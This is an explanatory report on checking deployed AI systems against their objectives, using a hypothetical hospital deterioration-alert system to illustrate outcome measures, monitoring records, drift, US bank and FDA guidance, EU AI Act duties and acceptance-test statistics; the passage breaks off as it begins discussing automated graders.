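# Outcome analysis and post-deployment monitoring of AI systems: checking that deployed systems still meet their objectives

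## Objectives, outputs and outcomes: what has to be checked

Outcome analysis compares what an AI system produced with what then happened in the world, and judges the result against the organisation's purpose in using the system. Post-deployment monitoring is broader and covers any repeated measurement of a deployed system, including measurements of speed, cost or security that do not involve outcomes. An organisation needs both to know whether the system does its job and whether it continues to do it.

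The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the provider is the one that develops or sells it. A hospital that buys warning software is a deployer, and the software company is its provider. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the terms in much the same way, except that an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name also counts as a provider, so a hospital running software it developed itself would be both. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The hospital may have bought the software for a different purpose, so a system can perform well in the Act's sense without meeting the deployer's objectives.

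Outcome analysis comes from banking, and post-deployment monitoring comes from software operations. US regulators were issuing guidance on model validation as early as May 2000. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made "outcomes analysis" one of three core elements of validation, alongside a review of the model's design and ongoing monitoring. One form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, in which the bank compares the model's forecasts with what happened over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The 2026 revision, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps this definition. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by 2008 software developers were converging on DevOps, the practice of building automated tests and monitoring into how teams write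 and run software, and that MLOps later did the same for machine learning.

### A hospital buys an alert system

In a hypothetical example, a hospital admits 10,000 patients a month, and 500 of them deteriorate, meaning that they die on a ward or need an emergency transfer to intensive care. The hospital buys software that reads vital signs and laboratory results and pages a nurse when a patient's risk crosses a set level. The provider quotes a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 20%.

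Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags, so the software flags 0.80 × 500 = 400 of the patients who deteriorate and misses 100. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by a real event. With a value of 20%, 400 true alerts mean a total of 400 ÷ 0.20 = 2,000 alerts a month, counting one per patient.

| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
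| No alert | 100 | 7,900 | 8,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Nurses therefore get about 67 pages a day, of which only 13 are about a patient who will deteriorate. The alerts are still highly informative, because a patient with an alert has a 20% risk of deteriorating, compared with 1.25% for a patient without one.

Real systems come close to these figures. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System, of which 4.6% involved a death on a ward or a transfer from a ward to intensive care. At the lower of two alert levels, a machine-learning score called eCART flagged 20.3% of all stays, including 83.8% of those with such an event. About 19% of the flagged stays had an event, which is the score's positive predictive value at that level. *Development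 and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* reports that earlier work on such scores aimed for a positive predictive value of 10–20%.

When Edelson and colleagues drew one random reading per stay and asked whether an event followed within 24 hours, the same score at the same alert level had a sensitivity of 52.2% rather than 80%. Both figures are correct, but they count different things. A deployer who reads "80% sensitivity" in a brochure should ask whether that means per patient or per reading, and within how many hours. Such differences may explain part of the spread in published results. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, scores in common use often detect fewer than 25% of events.

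A deployer also needs a baseline, the level of performance it compares later results with. For the hospital, the baseline might be last year's deaths and transfers, or the performance of a simpler tool. The choice of baseline changes the conclusion. In the Yale data, the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out without a computer, flagged 84.2% of stays with an event, slightly more than eCART did. eCART's advantage at that level was that it flagged 41,540 fewer patients.

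### From objective to outcome

The hospital bought the software to reduce deaths and emergency transfers. That reduction is the system's objective, the change in the world it is meant to bring about, and accurate alerts are only a means to it. The system produces an output, here an alert, which somebody may or may not act on. The outcome is what then happens to the patient, whether or not the system caused it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) uses a similar sequence, from inputs through outputs and outcomes to long-term impacts, and treats technical benchmarking as a separate job from finding out whether an intervention worked.

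The number of events the system prevents depends heavily on whether staff act on its alerts in time. Suppose that they do so for half of the 400 true alerts, and that treatment averts the death or transfer in a quarter of those 200 cases. The system then prevents 50 of the 500 events. Raising the software's sensitivity to 90% would increase that to about 56, while persuading staff to act in time on three quarters of the true alerts, with the software unchanged, would increase it to 75. The half and the quarter are guesses, and neither can be estimated from the provider's two figures.

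Any link can fail while the others hold, including the first, where the objective is translated into something software can predict. Transfer to intensive care is a common target because hospitals record it, but a transfer may save the patient. Edelson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which introducing an older version of eCART was associated with lower mortality and with more and earlier transfers to intensive care. A hospital that counted every transfer as a failure would have rated that system lower for those additional transfers. The invented hospital's objective therefore has to specify *emergency* transfers, and somebody has to decide which transfers those are.

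A correct output can also come too late to use. At the higher alert level in the Yale comparison, the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of these scores, gave a median warning of one hour, compared with 11 hours for eCART. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted every missed event as zero hours of warning, and the Epic index missed nearly half of the events. Late and missed warnings need different remedies, but a hospital cannot tell from the median alone which problem it has.

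A trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis shows that accurate outputs can fail to improve outcomes. *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) compared eight wards running the same prediction software. On four of them, chosen at random, the software paged the charge nurse, who was to assess the patient and call a doctor. On the other four, it stored the alerts without notifying anyone. The alerts did identify patients at higher risk, since 10.4% of flagged patients died, against 1.2% of the rest. But among flagged patients, 127 of 1,194 (10.6%) died on the wards with paging and 117 of 1,159 (10.1%) on the wards without it. Transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly either. A hospital that tracked only the accuracy of its alerts would have missed this lack of improvement. The software failed to predict 59% of all transfers,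 but that cannot explain the result, because the comparison covers only flagged patients. Bailey and colleagues suspected that the alerts did not help because they relied on a nurse phoning a doctor and no specific treatment followed.

An outcome can also improve without a demonstrated improvement in the process of care. Edelson and colleagues note that this happened with Kaiser Permanente's alert programme, where mortality fell. Perhaps staff changed something that the researchers did not measure. Still, when an outcome improves with no apparent change in what staff do, a deployer has reason to look for other causes, such as a milder winter or a new ward team.

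Sometimes a system's outputs do lead to better outcomes. The *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, tested a score that draws on nurses' records. Across the trial's 74 hospital units, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, as NEJM Journal Watch reported. That result is not yet typical. The *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found six studies of deterioration alerts in use that reported hospital mortality. Four showed a numerical improvement, which was statistically significant in one, though two other research groups found significant falls on related measures such as death within 30 days. Because deaths are rare, small studies can miss a real benefit, so these results are weak evidence that alerts fail, but they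 are good evidence that an alert's accuracy alone doesn't establish that it reduces deaths.

### Requirements and labels

To check a system, a deployer first turns its objective into requirements. A functional requirement is something the system must do, such as flag at least 80% of patients who deteriorate. A non-functional requirement is a condition on how the system runs, such as that an alert must reach the nurse's pager within one minute of the reading that triggered it. The system may go into use only if it passes an acceptance test, with a pass mark that the parties agree in advance. The deployer also sets thresholds for the system once it is in use, which are values at which a named person must investigate or act. For example, a hospital might require its head of nursing to investigate whenever fewer than 15% of a month's alerts precede a real event.

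Scoring any of this requires labels, which are the correct answers for each case. For a patient flagged on Monday, the label might be whether she died on the ward or went to intensive care by Tuesday. Hospitals get their labels within days, but a bank that makes a 20-year loan may wait years. If the bank turns an applicant down, it never learns whether that person would have repaid.

Even the hospital's labels become unreliable once people act on the alerts. If staff prevent 50 events, as in the calculation above, only 450 patients deteriorate, 350 of them after an alert. Measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 78%, and positive predictive value from 20% to 17.5%, because each patient whose deterioration staff prevented now counts as a false alarm. Both measures fall further as staff prevent more of these events. The silent wards in St Louis avoided this problem. A trial run before anyone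 uses the alerts also avoids it, but only until the system goes into use. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation checked the outputs of its own deterioration model in this way throughout 2024 and put the system into use in May 2025.

### Why a system that passed can fail later

An acceptance test describes one version of a system, on one set of cases, at one time. Any of these can change.

The inputs may change, which is called data drift. For example, the hospital may open a ward for older patients, and the software then receives kinds of readings it rarely received before. A score's performance depends on the patients, as the Yale data show. Edelson and colleagues measured the chance that a score ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not. Within the same health system, this was 0.931 for eCART at one campus and 0.866 at the campus with the oldest patients. For the Epic index,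 it was 0.856 and 0.727.

A change in the mix of patients can worsen the performance figures even if the software separates sick patients from well ones exactly as before. Suppose the invented hospital takes in healthier patients, so that 250 deteriorate each month. The software still flags 80% of them, which is 200. It also flags 16.8% of the others, the same rate as in the original table (1,600 of 9,500), which now gives 1,642 false alerts. Only 200 of the 1,842 alerts are true, so the positive predictive value has fallen from 20% to 11%, and nurses have nearly as many alerts to answer as before.

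Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, a low oxygen reading that used to precede an emergency may no longer do so once hospitals adopt a new treatment. The inputs may look the same as before, so a check on the inputs alone can miss the drift.

The provider may also replace the model in a routine update. The hospital has changed nothing itself, so it may not know that its acceptance test was done on a version it no longer runs. The UK guidance advises evaluators to specify which AI model an intervention used. Without that record, nobody can match a drop in performance to a release.

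The way staff respond to a system can also change. Nurses who answer 54 false alarms a day may begin to answer more slowly, and Edelson and colleagues warn that staff are likely to ignore tools with high false alarm rates. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system from the CONCERN trial computes its hourly scores partly from how often and when nurses assess a patient. If nurses came to trust the scores and checked less often on patients rated as safe, they would change the data the system uses. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but it would be worth watching for.

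Finally, a system's purpose can change without any change to the software. A hospital manager might start using patients' risk scores to decide how many nurses each ward gets, or who gets priority for an intensive care bed, when the provider tested the scores for neither use. In 2011, the Federal Reserve expected banks to verify, as part of ongoing monitoring, that any extension of a model beyond its original scope was valid.

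No one method catches all of these failures. The kinds of evidence differ in what they can settle, as the hospital's own questions show.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Documents | What did we say the system was for, and what do the rules oblige us to record? |
| Pre-release tests | Does this version meet our requirements on cases chosen in advance? |
| Statistical theory | Which changes could we detect at all, with labels and without them? |
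| Experiments | Do drift detectors and repairs work when researchers know what changed? |
| Field studies | Did the predictions match what happened to real patients? |
| Live usage data | What are staff doing with the system now, and what does it produce? |
| Trials with people | Do decisions and outcomes improve because staff have the system? |
| Surveys | What do other deployers monitor, and what do they leave out? |
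| Case reports | How have systems in use missed their objectives, and who noticed? |

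## Putting the objective in writing: the record a deployer needs and what rules require

A year after the invented hospital switches on its alerts, its board will want to know whether they were worth buying. To answer that, the board needs to know what the hospital was trying to achieve, how many patients deteriorated before the software was in use, and how large an improvement the hospital was counting on. If nobody wrote these down beforehand, the people who chose the software will have to reconstruct them, and they can easily settle on whichever comparison makes the purchase look good. A deployer can avoid this by completing a short monitoring record before the system goes into use. It may revise the record later, as long as it dates each change, gives a reason and keeps the old version.

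### A monitoring record for the hospital

The record starts with the software version and its intended use. The hospital wants the software to page a ward nurse to assess any patient who is likely to die on the ward or need an emergency transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The record also lists excluded uses, which here are setting the number of nurses per ward and deciding who gets an intensive care bed. A manager who later wants to use the scores for staffing has to request a change to the record, so colleagues can ask for evidence first.

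The next entries are the objective, which is fewer deaths and emergency transfers, and the definitions staff need to count them. The hospital might call a transfer an emergency only if the patient needs a ventilator, or drugs to maintain blood pressure, within an hour of the move. A records clerk can apply that rule without knowing whether the patient had an alert.

The hospital then chooses a measure of benefit, a measure of harm and a measure for a subgroup. In the table, we assume that the system starts on 1 January and that the hospital admits 10,000 patients a month, 3,000 of them aged 75 or over. An "event" is a death on a ward or an emergency transfer.

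| | Benefit | Harm | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | All events | Events among patients who had no alert | Events among patients aged 75 or over |
| Baseline without the system | 500 a month, from the previous year | 100 a month, from a silent trial run | 200 a month, from the previous year |
| Expected with the system | 450 a month | 100 a month | 181 a month |
| Threshold | Average above 475 a month over a quarter | Above 120 in any month | Average above 190 a month over a year |
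| Data source | Patient records | Patient records and alert log | Patient records |
| Delay before labels arrive | Two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| First review | Mid-April | Mid-February | Mid-January of the next year |
| Owner | Medical director | Head of nursing | Medical director |
| Action on breach | Investigate; suspend after a second breach in a row | Investigate within a week; roll back if the software has changed | Investigate; restrict alerts to younger patients and score the others by hand |

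The expected 450 comes from the earlier guess that staff would prevent 50 events a month. The threshold of 475 is halfway between 450 and the 500 events expected if the alerts have no benefit. Over a quarter the hospital admits 30,000 patients, and with no benefit it should see about 1,500 events, with a standard deviation of 38. A system with no benefit would then fall below the limit of 1,425 events about 2% of the time, and a system with the full benefit would exceed it about as rarely. If the hospital applied the same limit to single months, it would reach the wrong answer about one time in eight.

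These odds assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that results vary only by chance. A bad flu winter alone could cause a breach of the limit, which is one reason to investigate before doing anything more drastic. An average below 475 would also not prove that the alerts caused the improvement.

The harm measure is included because nurses may check less often on patients the software has not flagged. Its baseline has to come from a silent run with the pages switched off, because no patient could count as unflagged before there was any software. Unlike sensitivity, this count does not get worse when staff successfully treat flagged patients. Chance alone would push it above 120 in about one month in 50. A rise could mean that nurses are checking less often or that the software has begun to miss more patients, and the hospital cannot tell which from the count alone. At ten minutes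 each, 1,600 false alerts a month would take up about 267 hours of nurses' time, and the hospital may want a limit on that as well.

Smaller groups need longer measurement periods. Suppose the software flags 150 of the 200 older patients who deteriorate each month. On the same assumptions as before, staff would prevent about 19 of those events. A quarter's data could not reliably distinguish that effect from chance, so the hospital uses a full year. A problem could go undetected during that year, so the head of nursing should also split the monthly harm count by age.

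An investigation might consist of two senior nurses reading the notes of 50 patients. It is the right first response when the expected benefit does not appear, because the fault may lie in what staff do after an alert, as the researchers in St Louis suspected. In that case, changing the software will not help. The deployer can roll back to the previous version only if the contract obliges the provider to keep it available. Suspending the system means returning to a manual score, so nurses have to keep practising with one.

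### How a badly chosen measure defeats the check

A deployer can complete the whole record and still not know whether the system meets its objective if the measure is a poor substitute, or proxy, for that objective. A well-known example comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The data date from 2013 to 2015, so the results do not describe how any current product performs.

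The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's medical spending for the next year, using the current year's insurance claims and no information on race. The health system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At one large academic hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their later costs and their medical records. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But the score did not reflect need equally well. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients cost about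 $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. The likely reasons include practical barriers to getting care and the way the health system treated Black patients.

The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

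A monitoring record that used cost as its measure would have shown no problem, no matter how often anyone reviewed it. Cost was an understandable choice, because the programme aimed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

Human oversight did little to correct the problem. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been selected at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health in that group had been selected.

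Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This test used existing data, so it is evidence that the scores became less biased but does not show whether care improved.

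A deployer should therefore include at least one measure that differs from what the software predicts. The invented hospital's record has no such measure, because the software predicts deaths and emergency transfers and the hospital counts the same two events. If intensive care is full, doctors cannot transfer anyone, and the count may fall while patients fare worse. Some of these patients will die on the ward and still be counted, but others may die after they leave. The hospital could add deaths from any cause within 30 days of admission, which do not depend on whether a bed was free. The share of alerts that nurses acknowledge would be a much weaker addition, because a nurse can acknowledge an alert without seeing the patient.

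### US bank guidance

Official texts call for parts of such a record, though the ones discussed here do not require a deployer to write down how things stood without the system. The most detailed text on outcome analysis is SR 26-2, which three US bank regulators jointly issued in April 2026 to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. In the Federal Reserve's copy, outcomes analysis "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes" to assess performance "relative to model objectives and business use". A bank cannot do this unless it has stated its objectives, and the regulators write that effective development generally begins with a "clear statement of purpose".

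They also assume that a bank has "established performance thresholds". If results persistently fall outside these, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles cover models that a bank buys, even though the vendor may withhold the code, data or method. A hospital that buys alert software is in a similar position. It can compare alerts with outcomes without knowing how the software works.

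The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. If the hospital's medical director or head of nursing championed the purchase, somebody else should be responsible for that person's measure in the record.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but regulators may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to rely on their general risk management for those systems.

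That exclusion covers the systems for which correct answers are often hardest to define. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced a plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request is an early step and may not lead to rules.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act creates binding duties, but the ones on monitoring apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for credit scoring and recruitment, and some medical devices. Under Article 26, which the European Commission publishes as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers of such systems must:

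- monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them;
- suspend the system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
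- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

A deployer that follows the provider's monitoring instructions may not be checking its own objective. The hospital could probably comply without counting deaths and emergency transfers, unless the instructions require it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for the hospital's yearly review. If it deleted its alert log after six months, it could not tell in January which patients had gone without an alert the previous spring. A bank that waits years to see whether borrowers repay would need to keep logs far longer. A deployer should decide how long to keep logs based on its own label delay and review dates, within the limits of data protection law.

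Article 27 comes closer to requiring a written record. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if the harm occurs. But they need not state the benefit they expect, and the requirement does not apply to systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices.

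The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Some of the data may come from deployers. The purpose is to check that the system still complies with the Act, so the provider's plan does not replace the hospital's record. The hospital should still ask to see the plan and find out which data the provider expects.

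Article 73 of the AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, 2026). Providers must normally report an incident within 15 days after they or the deployer become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline.

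Little of this would apply to the hospital, because Article 73 limits reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights obligations. A death involving the alert software would not fall under the ten-day rule, and the hospital would have to look to the separate rules on medical devices. During its investigation, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has informed the authorities. That provision is still worth copying into any record. Likewise, a hospital that rolls back a faulty version should first save the version number, the settings and the logs.

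None of the high-risk duties has taken effect in practice. The EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers' duties now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, which include the medical device rules, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Articles 72 and 73 belong to a chapter that already applies, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the same new dates.

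The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended text instead calls for guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the duties of providers of Annex III systems begin.

### FDA change control plans and the 2025 request for comment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, mostly deals with providers. When a provider applies to market a device, it can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the updates it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the provider can release updates that fit it without a new application. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022.

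These plans let providers correct a deteriorating model quickly, but they also allow a new version to reach a deployer without a new FDA review. The hospital's contract should therefore require notice of every update, and the head of nursing should compare the harm count before and after each one. Deciding whether to use a new version at all requires an acceptance test.

The FDA has been less definite about monitoring. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary, describes how the agency moved from an early idea of a special pathway for adaptive algorithms to recommendations covering a product's whole life cycle, including continuous monitoring. In September 2025 the agency asked how hospitals and companies do this monitoring in practice. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that many AI devices are evaluated mainly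 through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which can provide a baseline but are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

Many of the agency's questions correspond to lines in the hospital's record. It asked which measures people use and over what period, where the data come from, what triggers a closer look, and how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance. It also asked how users' behaviour affects a device over time. The agency said the request was neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

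Several steps have followed, but none has created a general monitoring duty for hospitals. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which included monitoring after release. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. In December 2026 Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, wrote that the agency had commissioned a system for tracking AI devices after release. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices, and Yesil notes that regulators lack a central way to follow their performance in use.

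Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

### Are written duties worth the effort?

Critics object that such duties produce paperwork without making anyone safer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the FDA's aim of safe and effective devices in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Its argument concerns how strict the rules should be and does not rule out monitoring.

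The objection that these records are only paperwork is partly right. An organisation can describe a system's purpose, oversight and risks at length without recording any number that could later be used to prove the description wrong, and Article 27 would allow that. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a clear purpose, an industry-standard accuracy measure and doctors to review its suggestions, but it still directed help away from sicker patients.

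Another objection is that monitoring finds harm only after people have suffered it. Under the hospital's record, a breach cannot come to light until six weeks after the start, and a lack of benefit for older patients could go unnoticed for a year. The EU's postponement adds to the delay. This is a good reason to test systems before release and run them silently first, but those steps don't replace monitoring, because some failures, such as nurses relaxing their checks, cannot occur until staff start using the system.

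The main reason to keep a written record is to fix the baseline. Suppose the hospital counts 480 events a month in its first quarter with the alerts. That is above the limit of 475 in its record, so the hospital investigates. Without a record, a supporter of the software could compare 480 with the 520 a month in the same quarter of the previous year and report a fall of 40, while a sceptic could compare it with the 470 a month in the previous summer and report a rise of 10. Either comparison might be defensible, so the hospital has to choose one before it sees the result.

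A written objective also lets outsiders find mistakes the deployer missed. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source only because they knew what the algorithm was built to predict and had data on its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. They note that researchers without such access can usually only guess why an algorithm treats groups differently.

None of the official texts described here cites a comparison between deployers that kept such records and deployers that did not, so the case for keeping them rests on argument. The cost is easier to judge. The hospital's record fits on a page or two, and most of its data come from records the hospital already keeps. The silent run and the clerk's time are the expensive parts, but without them the hospital would have no baseline for harm and no reliable count of emergency transfers.

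## Acceptance tests: function, performance and security before release

The hospital runs an acceptance test on every new version of the software before nurses use it, and its monitoring record covers the software after that. *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists acceptance testing as the last of four common levels, after tests of single pieces of code, the links between them and the whole system. For AI, the specification adds tests of the data and the model. A deployer that buys finished software usually has to rely on the provider for all testing before the acceptance test.

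Standards help a deployer decide what to test, but the deployer has to set the pass marks. ISO/IEC 25059, whose current edition dates from 2023, lists qualities that a buyer might set requirements for, such as robustness, transparency and the user's ability to control the system. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems*, the European version of a draft second edition, adds environmental sustainability and the quality of AI services. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, the standard also modifies the usual software definition of correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". The hospital's alert software, for example, performs as advertised even though it misses one deteriorating patient in five, so its pass marks have to be rates.

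### Drawing the cases and setting the pass mark

The most useful test cases come from the deployer's own work. The hospital can take all 10,000 admissions from a month before it had the software, replay each patient's readings through it, and compare the alerts with what happened to the patients. Nobody was acting on alerts that month, so the alerts cannot have affected those outcomes. Using every admission also stops staff from picking the cases they remember, which tend to be unusual. The replay has to release each laboratory result at the time staff could first see it, because software that receives results early will look better than it is.

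An ordinary month contains few examples of rare but dangerous situations. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, recommend in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* choosing cases from "critical user journeys", the steps a particular user takes towards a goal, and including foreseeable misuse. For the hospital, one such case might be a patient who changes wards while an alert is still open. Staff should score constructed cases separately, because mixing them with the month's admissions would distort the rates.

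If the provider adjusts the alert level to suit the hospital's patients, it has to use different data from the acceptance test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public AI institutes, suggests using 70–80% of test items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final result. It lists mixing the two sets among the most common and consequential mistakes. The exact split matters little to a hospital with years of records, which can give the provider records from March, for example, and keep those from April for the test.

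The hospital then writes down the pass mark before anyone runs the test. It requires the software to flag at least 80% of patients who deteriorate, which is 400 of the 500 such patients in the test. The number flagged has a standard deviation of about nine, so with a pass mark of 400, software that truly flags 80% would fail almost half the time. With a mark of 392, such software passes about five times in six, while software that truly flags 75% passes less than one time in 20. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues advise clinical and development teams to set these marks together, according to the clinical risk of each application, rather than rely on universal cut-offs.

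Software can pass overall but fail for one group of patients. In the earlier example, it flags 150 of the 200 patients aged 75 or over who deteriorate (75%) and 250 of the 300 younger ones (83%). The hospital should set a separate pass mark for older patients and include more of them in the test, because the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 200 patients who deteriorated, compared with 3.5 with 500. Two and a half months of records would supply 500 older patients who deteriorated.

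### How many cases show that a failure is rare

Some failures are so serious that the hospital wants evidence that they are very rare. Suppose version 2 of the software adds a short note, written by a language model, telling the nurse why the software flagged the patient. A note that gives the wrong drug allergy could kill somebody, so the hospital wants the rate of such errors to be below 1%.

If the true rate were exactly 1%, the probability that *n* independent notes were all free of the error would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. So if the hospital checks 299 representative notes and finds no such error, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If it allows one error, the probability of passing at a 1% rate is 0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 473.

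| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, no failures allowed | Tests needed, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The larger test is less likely to reject good software. A version that makes the error once in 1,000 notes passes the 299-note test 74% of the time and the 473-note test 92% of the time. The hospital has to choose one of the tests before it starts. If it starts with 299 notes, finds one error and then extends the test to 473, the chance of accepting software with a 1% error rate rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

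The calculation assumes independent cases that resemble those in real use. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 results, but they provide little evidence about patients unlike those 30. Repeats are still useful because a language model can write different notes from the same record. According to NAAIMES, outputs vary even at "temperature zero", a setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests.

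The way a tester combines repeated runs also changes the result. If the model gets a particular note right in 90% of runs, it gets all five out of five right only 59% of the time, but it almost always gets at least one right. A provider that reports the best of five attempts therefore overstates the quality the nurse will get, since she sees only one version of each note.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

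The hospital should keep the test set, along with each version's result on every case, because an update can lower quality and still pass. Detecting a small fall takes a large test. Suppose nurses judge 70% of the current notes complete, and the true figure for the new version is 67%. That would mean 60 more incomplete notes a month. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% "power") at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs this many runs of each version:

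*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The formula is for unpaired runs, in which each version gets its own set of cases. Some patients are harder to summarise than others, so one version may get more of the hard cases by chance.

Running both versions on the same cases removes that source of noise, and only the cases where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that only the old version succeeds on 6.5% of cases and only the new one on 3.5%. The success rate still falls by three points, but the results differ on 10% of cases, so the hospital needs about 7.85 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 870 cases. If they differed on 20%, it would need about 1,740. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would differ on 43% of cases and pairing would save nothing. A pilot on 100 cases gives a rough estimate of how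 often the results differ.

With 300 paired cases, the hospital would miss this fall more than half the time. Regressions in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code also got past pre-release tests. These simple formulas don't describe the uncertainty well when a test runs each case several times. NIST, the US standards institute, applied more general statistical models to the scores of 22 language models on three public benchmarks. In many cases, the statistical models measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

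### Checking an automated grader against people

Hospital records show whether a patient died or went to intensive care, but somebody has to read a note to judge its quality. The paired comparison above involves 1,740 notes, which would take a nurse 145 hours at five minutes each. Many organisations therefore use an automated grader, a language model that scores outputs against a written marking scheme.

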